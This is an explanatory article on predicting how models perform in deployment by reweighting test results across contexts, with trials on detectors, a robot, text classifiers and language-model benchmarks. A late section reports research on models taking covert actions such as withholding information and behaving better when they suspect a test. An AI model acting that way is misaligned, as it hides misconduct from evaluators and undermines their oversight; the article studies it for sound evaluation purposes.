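It is often easier to start from the accuracy the customer needs. Suppose this is at least 75%. The prediction is 7.5 points higher, so the detector would become unacceptable if accuracy fell by more than 25 points on clear nights, 15 points on all nights or 7.5 points in every context. To allow for sampling error as well, the customer could use the lower end of the 95% interval, 79.0%, instead of the prediction. A fall of about 13 points on clear nights would then be enough to make the detector unacceptable.

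To judge whether such a fall is plausible, the developers can ask what hidden variable would cause it. If the variable has two values, the fall equals the difference between the success rates for those values multiplied by the change in either value's share. For lighting, the fall is 40 × 0.50 = 20 points. A fall of 25 points would require the unlit share of clear-night pedestrians to rise from 25% to 87.5%.

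The analysis also applies to the choice between detectors. The second detector's predicted accuracy is four points higher. Because half of the customer's pedestrians appear at night, this lead would disappear if the second detector's night-time success rates fell by eight points more than the first's. If both detectors' success rates fell by the same number of points in each context, the lead would stay the same.

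Differences between test sites can suggest how large a drop in success rate to assume, but they may understate the real drop. In the comparison of two cities, the clear-night rate in the worse city was eight points below the average. Assuming a drop of that size would have lowered the prediction only to 80.1%, still 3.6 points above the customer's true accuracy, because neither city's streets were as dark as the customer's.

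## How close published predictions came to observed performance

Researchers have tested reweighted predictions by labelling the operating data too, then comparing the predicted success rate with the observed one. The errors ranged from under 0.2 to well over 10 percentage points. They were smallest when researchers changed only how often each context occurred, and mostly larger when the camera, country or dataset changed as well.

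### A simulated robot

In the 2019 trial, O'Brien and colleagues trained a small neural network to control a simulated robot. The robot moves five inches forward or back every second for 100 seconds while an obstacle crosses its path. It succeeds if it reaches a goal up to 50 inches away without a collision. Missing the goal is a task failure, and a collision is a harmful failure.

A scenario consists of the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time at which it starts moving (0 to 10 seconds) and the distance to the goal. The researchers drew 100,000 test scenarios with all values equally likely, and the robot succeeded in 90.35% of them. Another 4.18% ended in task failures, all at obstacle speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less, and 5.47% ended in harmful failures, all with goals at least 38.47 inches away. The researchers divided each variable into ten equal ranges, which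 gave 1,000 regions with about 100 tests each.

They then predicted the rates of success, task failure and harmful failure under four new sets of conditions, and ran 100,000 simulations for each set. The distribution of the obstacle's starting time did not change.

| Condition | Obstacle speed | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform, 0–10 | Uniform, 0–30 |
| 2 | Uniform, 0–10 | Uniform, 30–50 |
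| 3 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30–50 |
| 4 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Normal, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

All twelve predictions were within two points of the observed rates, although O'Brien and colleagues note that predictions were poorer for the normal distributions.

Conditions 1 and 2 are an easy test because their limits coincide with region boundaries and scenarios are spread evenly within each region, as in testing. The prediction for condition 2 is therefore the result for the 40% of test scenarios with goals beyond 30 inches. These scenarios included all the harmful failures, so the predicted harmful-failure rate is 5.47% / 0.40 = 13.7%. The overall test rate of 5.47% would have been about eight points too low. With so many simulations, sampling error should be only about 0.2 points.

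In condition 3, speeds are no longer spread evenly within a region, and we can estimate how much this matters. The task failure rate of 4.18% is close to the 4.0% (8% × 50%) expected if the robot failed whenever the speed was at most 0.80 and the goal lay beyond the obstacle's lower edge, at 25 inches. If so, the robot failed in about 80% of the tests with distant goals and speeds in the slowest range (0 to 1).

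The normal distribution also produces negative speeds, which the researchers set to zero, so the obstacle never moves in about 6.7% of draws. With these included, 15.9% of scenarios fall in the slowest range, and 86% of those have a speed of at most 0.80, compared with 80% in testing. The formula would predict task failures in 0.159 × 80% = 12.7% of scenarios, while the true rate would be 13.6%. If the negative draws were discarded instead, the prediction would be about half a percentage point too high, because the remaining draws in that range are more often near 1 than near 0.

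If the weights had left out the clipped draws, the predicted rate would have been about 7.4%, an error of six points. The reported errors of at most two points suggest that the researchers included the clipped draws. Moving the region boundary from 1 to 0.80 would remove this source of error. In condition 4, clipping also puts about 6.7% of the goals at exactly 50 inches, the far end of the range where collisions happen.

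The test results also showed where the robot needed protection, so O'Brien and colleagues added a safety function. It limits the goal distance the network receives to 37.97 inches, but the robot must still reach the original goal. In 100,000 new tests, harmful failures fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, and the success rate rose to 95.19%. They ran these tests only under the original test conditions.

### Photographs and comments with a changed mix

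In the 2021 pedestrian trial, which used real images, O'Brien and colleagues measured Faster R-CNN's detection rates on 10,000 Berkeley Deep Drive images. They divided the other 70,000 into four operating domains by time of day (day or night) and pedestrian group size (small or large). A large group had at least five pedestrians of the same kind (in the road or off it). They defined each context by image brightness, scene type and whether the pedestrian was in the road.

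Observed detection rates ranged from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians off the road and 2 to 5 points for those in the road. Group size was not a context feature, so the trial tested whether success rates stay stable when something outside the contexts changes. However, the researchers counted the context frequencies directly in the annotated operating images, and a developer with only weather records would have an additional source of error. The researchers also don't report how far off the plain test score would have been, so we can't tell how much reweighting improved the predictions.

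All four predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to untested contexts, which they counted as failures. But the test set had only 484 such pedestrians, so a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points even before reweighting. All four predictions used the same cases, so one unlucky sample could have lowered them all. The largest error, for large groups in the road at night, is weak evidence for either explanation because that domain contained only one image.

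In their tests of the MANDOLINE framework, Chen and colleagues created a simpler shift. They took classifiers that label celebrity faces in the CelebA dataset as male or female, and raised the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30%. One network was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones, so we can check the prediction by hand:

0.70 × 97.5% + 0.30 × 91% = 95.6%.

The prediction matches the observed accuracy. On average, the framework's estimates were off by 0.16 points, compared with 1.74 and 1.96 points for the unadjusted scores of the two types of network. Blur was the only feature the researchers deliberately changed, and they had correct labels for it. The blurry photographs have an importance weight of 30, which reduces the effective sample size to about a tenth of the test set. The same shift would therefore be much harder to correct with a small test set.

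Another experiment used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The researchers changed how often comments mentioned each of eight identity groups. The unadjusted score was off by 1.62 points and MANDOLINE's estimate by 0.12. A standard alternative, which trains a classifier to distinguish test cases from operating cases, was off by only 0.03 points. Replacing the group labels with imperfect keyword searches, such as "man" or "men" for male, left MANDOLINE's error almost unchanged at 0.10 points.

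### New cameras and new datasets

O'Brien and colleagues also used their Berkeley success rates to predict detection rates on two datasets recorded by other teams. They used 1,031 images from JAAD, recorded in North America and Europe, and 3,475 from Cityscapes, recorded in 50 German cities. The errors were around ten percentage points, and the smallest was five, for pedestrians in the road in JAAD. The predictions were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so developers couldn't correct both with the same fixed adjustment.

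According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a gap between predicted and observed performance means that outcomes differ between the two populations within contexts, once errors in the estimates have been ruled out.

For Cityscapes, the context frequencies were close to exact, because the researchers measured brightness in the images and knew that every scene was a city street. Counting untested contexts as failures could only have lowered the prediction, which was already too high. For pedestrians off the road, sampling error is probably much smaller than ten points, given more than 11,000 test cases. The detector must therefore have done worse in Germany within the same contexts.

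The JAAD error has more possible causes. O'Brien and colleagues labelled the scene type in only 100 images and multiplied the scene-type frequencies by the brightness frequencies, which assumes that scene type and brightness are independent. The rule for untested contexts may also have lowered the prediction.

Image resolution can't fully explain the change within contexts. The researchers counted every pedestrian whose box covered at least 300 pixels. Cityscapes images have more than twice as many pixels as Berkeley Deep Drive images, so the pedestrians counted in Cityscapes could take up less of the image and may be harder to detect. But JAAD images are almost as large as those in Cityscapes, and the detector did better than predicted on JAAD. The researchers also determined who was "in the road" differently for each dataset, using drivable-area labels in Berkeley Deep Drive, manual labels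 in JAAD and outlines of the road surface in Cityscapes.

Chen and colleagues tested larger changes on text, using natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured eight models on SNLI, a dataset from a single genre, and predicted the models' accuracy on MNLI, which covers many genres. They had no labels for what differed between the datasets, so they defined contexts by the model's answer and its uncertainty.

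MANDOLINE's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the unadjusted score. The 95% intervals for these averages overlap (2.0 to 5.2 and 2.4 to 10.0), but the worst error fell more clearly, from 15.6 to 5.9 points. When the researchers merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, MANDOLINE's average error was 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 without adjustment. The other three reweighting methods did worse than no adjustment in this merged version.

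The predictions were better at ranking the models. The reported Kendall's tau of 0.786 means that 25 of the 28 pairs were in the right order. The only mistakes were among the top three models, whose accuracies were within about one point of each other.

The hardest test was HANS, a dataset in which the second sentence always uses only words from the first. In SNLI, 1.7% of such pairs have the answer "doesn't follow", while in HANS half do. A model that always answered "follows" for these pairs would be right on 98.3% of them in SNLI, so reweighting by word overlap alone would predict 98.3% accuracy on HANS, where the model would score 50%.

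Chen and colleagues added slicing functions to capture this change.

| Slicing functions | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 |
| Plus signs that the answer is "doesn't follow" | 11.8 |
| Plus sentence structure | 6.9 |
| Plus the model's uncertainty | 5.9 |
| Plus a classifier that recognises HANS | 0.6 |

The researchers had moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the test data. The classifier in the last row separated these examples perfectly from the SNLI ones, and reweighting with it alone gave an error of 1.2 points. The last step is therefore close to measuring accuracy on a small labelled sample from the operating domain. For developers without such a sample, the figure of 5.9 points is more relevant, although the added examples were also available for that estimate.

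Predictions based on film reviews were more accurate. The framework used test results on IMDB reviews to predict the accuracy of three models on four other sentiment datasets, with contexts defined only by the model's uncertainty. The average error was 0.2 points for Amazon reviews, 3.1 for rewritten IMDB reviews, 3.8 for Yelp reviews and 4.7 for Twitter posts. Accuracy on the Twitter posts had fallen by up to 23 points, so the framework predicted most of the drop.

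### Contexts defined by a decision tree

The 2022 method by O'Brien and colleagues uses a decision tree to find regions of a network's embedding space, which replace named contexts. They tested it on three tasks: recognising pedestrians in cropped images, distinguishing melanoma from harmless skin lesions, and distinguishing animals from objects. They claim it gave the best prediction in 13 of 15 cases, which came from three networks and five operating datasets.

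Six of those 13 are animal cases, where the researchers couldn't apply their 2021 context-based method because the images had no metadata. In the nine direct comparisons, the tree's prediction was closer seven times. That result comes from counting every image outside the tested regions as correctly classified. The 2021 method counts untested contexts as failures. When the tree also counts unknown images as failures, its prediction is closer in three comparisons, tied in one and further off in five.

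The paper reports F1 scores, which make it hard to see how large the errors were. Its example of pedestrians in JAAD fits the formula

F1 = 2 · min(p, q) / (p + q)

where p is the predicted accuracy and q the true accuracy. The tree predicted a failure rate of 10%, or 21% with unknown images counted as failures, while the true rate was 12%. The formula gives 0.989 and 0.946, and the published scores are 0.987 and 0.948, a difference that rounding can explain. Working backwards from the other scores gives the approximate errors below, averaged over the three networks.

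| Operating data | 2021 contexts (points) | Tree, unknown counted as correct (points) | Tree, unknown counted as failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, pedestrians | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| JAAD, pedestrians | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| CODaN, animals | n/a | 13 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | n/a | 10 | 3 |

Counting unknown images as correct gave predictions closer to observed performance in all six pedestrian cases, while counting them as failures did so in all six animal cases. The animal datasets included night scenes and very low-resolution images, which the test set lacked. Without labels, developers can't know which assumption will give the closer prediction, so they should report the whole range of predictions.

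For one network on skin lesions, the published scores imply a predicted accuracy of about 88% if the unknown images are counted as correct and 51% if they are counted as failures. The true accuracy was about 59%. The 2021 method came within four points of the true accuracy for this network but missed by more than ten points for the other two.

### Predictions across health databases

Independent researchers don't appear to have repeated the robot or pedestrian trials. The largest recent trial comes from medicine, where hospitals often can't share patient records but can publish summaries, such as average age or the share of patients with diabetes. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, proposed using these summaries to predict how well a risk model will work elsewhere. The method reweights patients in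 the available dataset until their statistics match those published for the other dataset (forum post, *Call for collaborators*).

The first tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data. *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) followed these with a benchmark on real data. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) then used five large US health data sources. Each source served in turn as the available dataset, with the others as external datasets.

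El-Hay and colleagues estimated the AUC to within 0.03 of its observed value in 95% of cases. The same share of estimates fell within 0.08 for calibration-in-the-large (which compares the average predicted risk with the observed frequency), 0.0002 for the Brier score, and 0.07 for the scaled Brier score.

The tiny Brier error is less impressive if the outcomes are rare, because Brier scores are then low anyway. When 1% of patients have an outcome, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk has a Brier score of only 0.0099. Likewise, an AUC error of 0.03 is small only if the AUC varied by much more than that between the data sources. The method's developers ran this benchmark, so an independent trial would still be useful.

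### Errors across the trials

| Trial | What changed | Error of prediction (points) | Error of plain test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Speeds and goals | Up to 2 | About 8 for harmful failures in condition 2 |
| Pedestrians off the road | Time of day, group size | 0.5–2.5 | Not reported |
| Pedestrians in the road | Time of day, group size | 2–5 | Not reported |
| CelebA | Share of blurry photographs | 0.16 | 1.74–1.96 |
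| CivilComments | Groups mentioned | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| SNLI to MNLI | Dataset | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| IMDB to four datasets | Dataset | 0.2–4.7 | Up to 23 |
| Berkeley to JAAD and Cityscapes | Dataset, cameras, places | 5 to about 10 | Not reported |

The trials differ in the type of change, but also in other ways, such as the task, the number of tests and the choice of contexts. The cleanest comparison is therefore within the 2021 pedestrian trial, which kept the detector, contexts and test results the same. Its predictions were off by 0.5 to 5 points on images from the same dataset and by 5 to about 10 points on images from elsewhere. A new dataset doesn't always cause a large error (it didn't for the Amazon reviews), but developers can't tell in advance whether theirs will.

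The small errors also come from favourable conditions. In the robot and CelebA trials, the researchers chose which factors would change and then reweighted by those same factors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the change. It considers cases where the population and data quality change together, as they might when a customer installs a different camera in a rainier city.

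The camera may therefore matter as much as the weather for the customer in the running example. If the vehicles use the same camera as the test set, in the same position, an error of a few points is plausible, and the predicted 82.5% leaves some margin above the required 75%. With a different camera, accuracy could be as low as 72.5%, since errors of ten points have occurred before.

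## Applying the method to language models and agents

The reweighting formula also works for language models, where a context is a type of request together with the conditions in which the model handles it. Useful context features include the type of task, the language and length of the request, the user's expertise, the tools the model can use, and the *harness*, which is the software around the model. The harness controls what text the model receives at each step and what is kept from earlier steps. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools.

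Several of these features appear to affect success in real use. The AI company Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude succeeded in 78% of conversations about everyday personal tasks and 61% of those about software development. Success was also lower on tasks that would take a person longer. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about three percentage points more often than newer users within the same narrow type of task. They may have learned to write better requests, or less successful users may have stopped using Claude.

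Combining all these features would produce too many contexts to test, so developers have to choose a few features. The most obvious is the type of task.

### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose a company wants to predict how well a model will serve its employees, who mostly want help with code. The benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, consists mostly of factual questions.

| Task type | Success rate | Benchmark mix | Usage mix |
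|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fixing code | 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Editing text | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overall success | | 79% | 70% |

The benchmark score is 79%, and the reweighted prediction is 0.20 × 90% + 0.60 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 70%. If the success rate on each task stays the same, any mix of these three tasks will give an overall success rate between 60% and 90%.

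The company must sort the benchmark tasks and its employees' requests by the same rules. If a question about an error message counts as "fixing code" in the benchmark but as a "factual question" in the usage log, each of those categories covers different kinds of request in the two sets, and its success rate may differ between them too. The simplest safeguard is to run the same classifier over both sets and have people check a sample of its labels.

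### Two harnesses, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

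| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Even the smallest difference is 35.9 points, while changing the task mix could move the company's prediction by at most 30. Changing the reasoning setting moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the other one, so developers can't measure the effect of a harness at one setting and add it to a score from another.

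These scores compare the number of actions the model takes with the number that people need, so a model can solve a game and still lose points. The formula can average such scores across contexts, but a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that the model solved 62.7% of the games.

An earlier experiment shows why the harness affects scores so much. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models,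 but its own products use the same settings.

This effect would not appear in a benchmark of separate questions, because answering them requires no memory of earlier steps. The harness is therefore likely to matter more for long agent tasks than for factual questions.

Reweighting by type of game can't turn one harness's score into the other's. If every test used the Standard harness and the product uses the other one, none of the product's operating contexts has been tested. This is easier to fix than missing snow photographs, because the company chooses its harness and can test with it. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different providers under the same conditions.

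Such comparisons are misleading when they don't account for the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

### How benchmark scores depend on the prompts

A benchmark average gives every prompt the same weight, although the prompts may not have been chosen to represent real use. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied how much this matters. They tested 8 to 14 language models on each of four benchmarks: two on common sense, one on judging whether a statement follows from a text, and one on summarising news stories.

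One study grouped prompts that the same models tended to get right or wrong. It then recalculated the scores, for example by keeping one representative prompt from each group or giving more weight to unusual prompts within a group. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

In another test, they drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the individual prompts. A model's score changed by up to 10% on three benchmarks and by up to 3% on the summarising benchmark. On the benchmark that tests whether statements follow from a text, the two best models changed places in about half the draws.

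However, these random weights don't resemble a change in use. Statisticians draw weights in the same way to estimate sampling error. If a model answers 70% of 1,200 prompts correctly, its randomly weighted score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws will be roughly 12 points apart. A change of 10% is therefore about what sampling error alone would produce on a benchmark of this size. Random weights on single prompts also leave the share of each task type almost unchanged, whereas the company's employees doubled the share of coding requests, so a real change in use can move a score further than these draws suggest.

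On the benchmark about whether statements follow from a text, Siska and colleagues found that prompts produced similar results across models when people had given similar explanations for the models' mistakes, such as a failure to add up losses, but not when the prompts merely had similar wording. Whether a request requires arithmetic may therefore be a better context feature than its topic. But the explanations came from people who had already seen a model fail, so developers would need another way to find such requests in a usage log.

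Wording can also affect accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) replaced benchmark questions with paraphrases and concluded that benchmarks are a reasonable way to compare models but overstate the models' absolute performance. Users don't phrase requests like exam questions, so predicted accuracy may be too high even if the mix of tasks matches deployment.

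Later work deals mainly with uncertainty. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) groups prompts by meaning and uses a statistical model to account for the similarity within groups. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that repeated runs often vary more than the usual formula for success rates predicts, especially for agents. Developers who run each agent task only once can't measure this variation, so they should repeat at least some tasks before calculating an interval.

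### Sources of usage data

The best weights come from the company's own request log. A company without one can start with published usage data, although these data describe other companies' users.

For its January report, Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai and one million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude matched each one to a work task in O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks, and labelled its purpose. Of the Claude.ai conversations, 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) added more than 30 types of output. Explanations were the main output in 17% of conversations, documents and reports in 15%, and guidance in 11%. These types are often closer to benchmark tasks than occupations are.

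The January sample covers free and individually paid accounts on the website. The API sample includes only requests sent directly to Anthropic and splits long sessions into individual request-response pairs. A company that wants to predict the success of a long agent session can't tell from these pairs how often such sessions occur.

OpenAI publishes similar data about ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, classified by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or expressing a view. The dataset excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The mix of requests also differs by country. In *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, OpenAI reports that multimedia requests make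 up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

Anthropic counts conversations on its website, while OpenAI counts messages. This choice of unit can change the weights as much as the choice between hours and pedestrians did for the detector. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. If half of all conversations were like this and the other half were one-message translations, the writing chats would make up 93% of messages. A success rate per completed task should be weighted by shares of tasks, which shares of conversations usually match more closely than shares of messages do.

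Occupation-based task sets offer another way to choose weights. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compare model and human outputs without knowing which is which. The set focuses on computer work and leaves out manual work. The model also receives its instructions at the start, so the set omits much of the discussion people need to find out what a client wants.

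With 30 tasks for each occupation, a plain average gives all 44 occupations the same weight. Employment statistics could supply better weights for estimating a model's success across the economy, but not for estimating its success in actual use. According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical occupations account for 4% of US employment, but their tasks accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations in its March report. If the hypothetical model's other two tasks split the remainder equally, its predicted success rate would be 84.0% with a coding share of 4% and 76.3% with a coding share of 35%.

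Published shares also go out of date quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this change to winter holidays and an increase in casual users. Personal use also varies within the week, rising from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

### When a better model attracts harder tasks

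People may change what they ask when they get a better language model, in which case the usage mix depends on the model whose success it is used to predict. The weather, by contrast, doesn't depend on which pedestrian detector a customer buys.

Suppose a new model fixes code successfully 75% of the time instead of 60%, and performs the same as the old one on the other two tasks. With the company's old usage mix, its predicted success rate is 79%, up from 70%. Suppose employees then notice the improvement and start requesting long software projects, which they had never tried before. If these make up 20% of requests and succeed 40% of the time, the overall rate is 0.80 × 79% + 0.20 × 40% = 71.2%, which is only slightly above the old model's 70% even though the new model is much better at fixing code.

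Anthropic's March report contains indirect evidence of this behaviour. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, the most capable type of model, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. The share of their conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 in a task's usual hourly wage, and the share among API users rose by 2.8 points. A task's wage is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and these figures compare models available at the same time, not an old model with its replacement.

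Across all Claude.ai users, the mix of tasks moved the other way. Anthropic released a more capable Opus in late November 2025, but by February the average hourly wage associated with tasks had fallen from $49.3 to $47.9, and requests had become slightly simpler. New users brought more everyday questions, and some coding had moved from the website to the API. Better models may attract harder tasks from existing users and easier ones from new users, so developers can't assume the mix will change in one direction.

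Groh, in *Context Shift from Test Benchmarks to Real-World Production Performance*, counts change over time among the shifts that developers can't adjust for without knowing how the data arise. The company could learn something about this by giving the new model to a random group of employees for a few weeks and seeing which tasks they bring to it and which of these the benchmark lacks. To choose between two models, the company should apply the same mix of tasks to both, then check whether the choice would change if each model were judged on the mix it attracts.

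### Scoring open-ended work

Success is harder to judge for a business plan than for pedestrian detection, because people can disagree about whether a plan is good. Many developers therefore ask a language model to judge the results. To measure its success rates, Anthropic had Claude judge conversations in which Claude had done the work. The company compared Claude's classifications with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describes its measures as directionally accurate but not exact.

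Even a judge with the same error rates on every task will distort the measured effect of a new task mix. Suppose it accepts 95% of successful answers but also 30% of failed ones. The hypothetical model's success rates of 90, 60 and 80% would appear as 88.5, 69 and 82%. The benchmark score would be 81.4% and the reweighted prediction 75.5%, so the measured fall would be 5.9 points, while the true fall is 9 points.

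If people check enough answers to measure these error rates, developers can apply the correction used for the program that mislabelled rain. It converts the accepted share of 75.5% into a success rate of (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 70%. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often for code than for prose, they need separate error rates for each task.

How much of a conversation the judge sees also matters. Anthropic estimated a success rate of 67% on Claude.ai and 49% for the API. One possible reason is that Claude.ai users can correct a bad first answer, while the API sample consists of single responses. The mix of tasks also differs, so the 18-point gap does not isolate either effect.

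Agents also need a separate score for harmful failures, because an agent can complete its task and still cause harm, for example by fixing a program but deleting a customer's files.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model may infer from an artificial scenario that it is in a test and behave differently. Stability within contexts then fails, even if testing and operation involve the same type of request.

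Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. After training intended to prevent such actions, the rate across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the fall came from models recognising the tests.

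Recognition acts like a context feature whose frequency changes between testing and use. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.5% of cases when it believes it is in a test, and in 3% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60% of test cases but only 5% of real ones, the rates are

testing: 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 3% = 1.5%

operation: 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 3% = 2.9%.

In principle, developers could split the test results by whether the model suspected a test, then reweight them. But they would have to know when it did, and some suspicions may not appear in its written reasoning. The cases in which it suspects nothing may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler. If the model suspected a test in every case, developers would have no results for the context that matters most, in which it suspects nothing.

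### Evaluating real requests directly

Developers who already have users can avoid importance weights by scoring a random sample of real requests. The sample reflects the current proportions of tasks, languages and users, including contexts nobody thought to list. If people judge 500 independent conversations and 70% succeed, the standard error is about two percentage points. Developers can also send the recorded requests to a new model before they release it. The model should be less likely to recognize that it is being tested than with invented scenarios, because real requests look like ordinary use.

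Replaying requests works best when each needs only one answer. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different answer. An agent's work also depends on files, websites and accounts that have since changed. Developers can build copies of these, but differences from the originals may affect the result or let the agent tell that it is being tested.

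The sample must also cover enough time. Anthropic's January and March reports each used about one week of data. In its June report, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Past requests also come only from existing users, so they are weak evidence about new customers or the harder tasks that a better model may attract. Rare harms are hard to rule out with a small sample. If 500 conversations contain no harmful failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

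Privacy limits what evaluators can read. Anthropic checked its Claude.ai classifiers on transcripts in which users had given feedback, because it had permission to read those, but it notes that they don't fully represent its traffic. People who send feedback may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so success rates from their conversations could be too high or too low. Companies may also merge small groups to protect users, as Anthropic did with rare occupations in its June survey. Merging can hide rare contexts in which a system has had few tests.

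None of these studies compares a reweighted prediction for a language model with its success in deployment. Siska and colleagues reweighted benchmark prompts but had no deployed outcomes to compare the results with. Anthropic estimates success in real conversations, but its reports don't include predictions of that success from benchmark results. Chen and colleagues came closest with an experiment on eight text models, but they used a second labelled dataset in place of real users. For a full check, a company would need to record its prediction before release, keep the model and harness the same, and then have people score a random sample of real conversations by the benchmark's rules.
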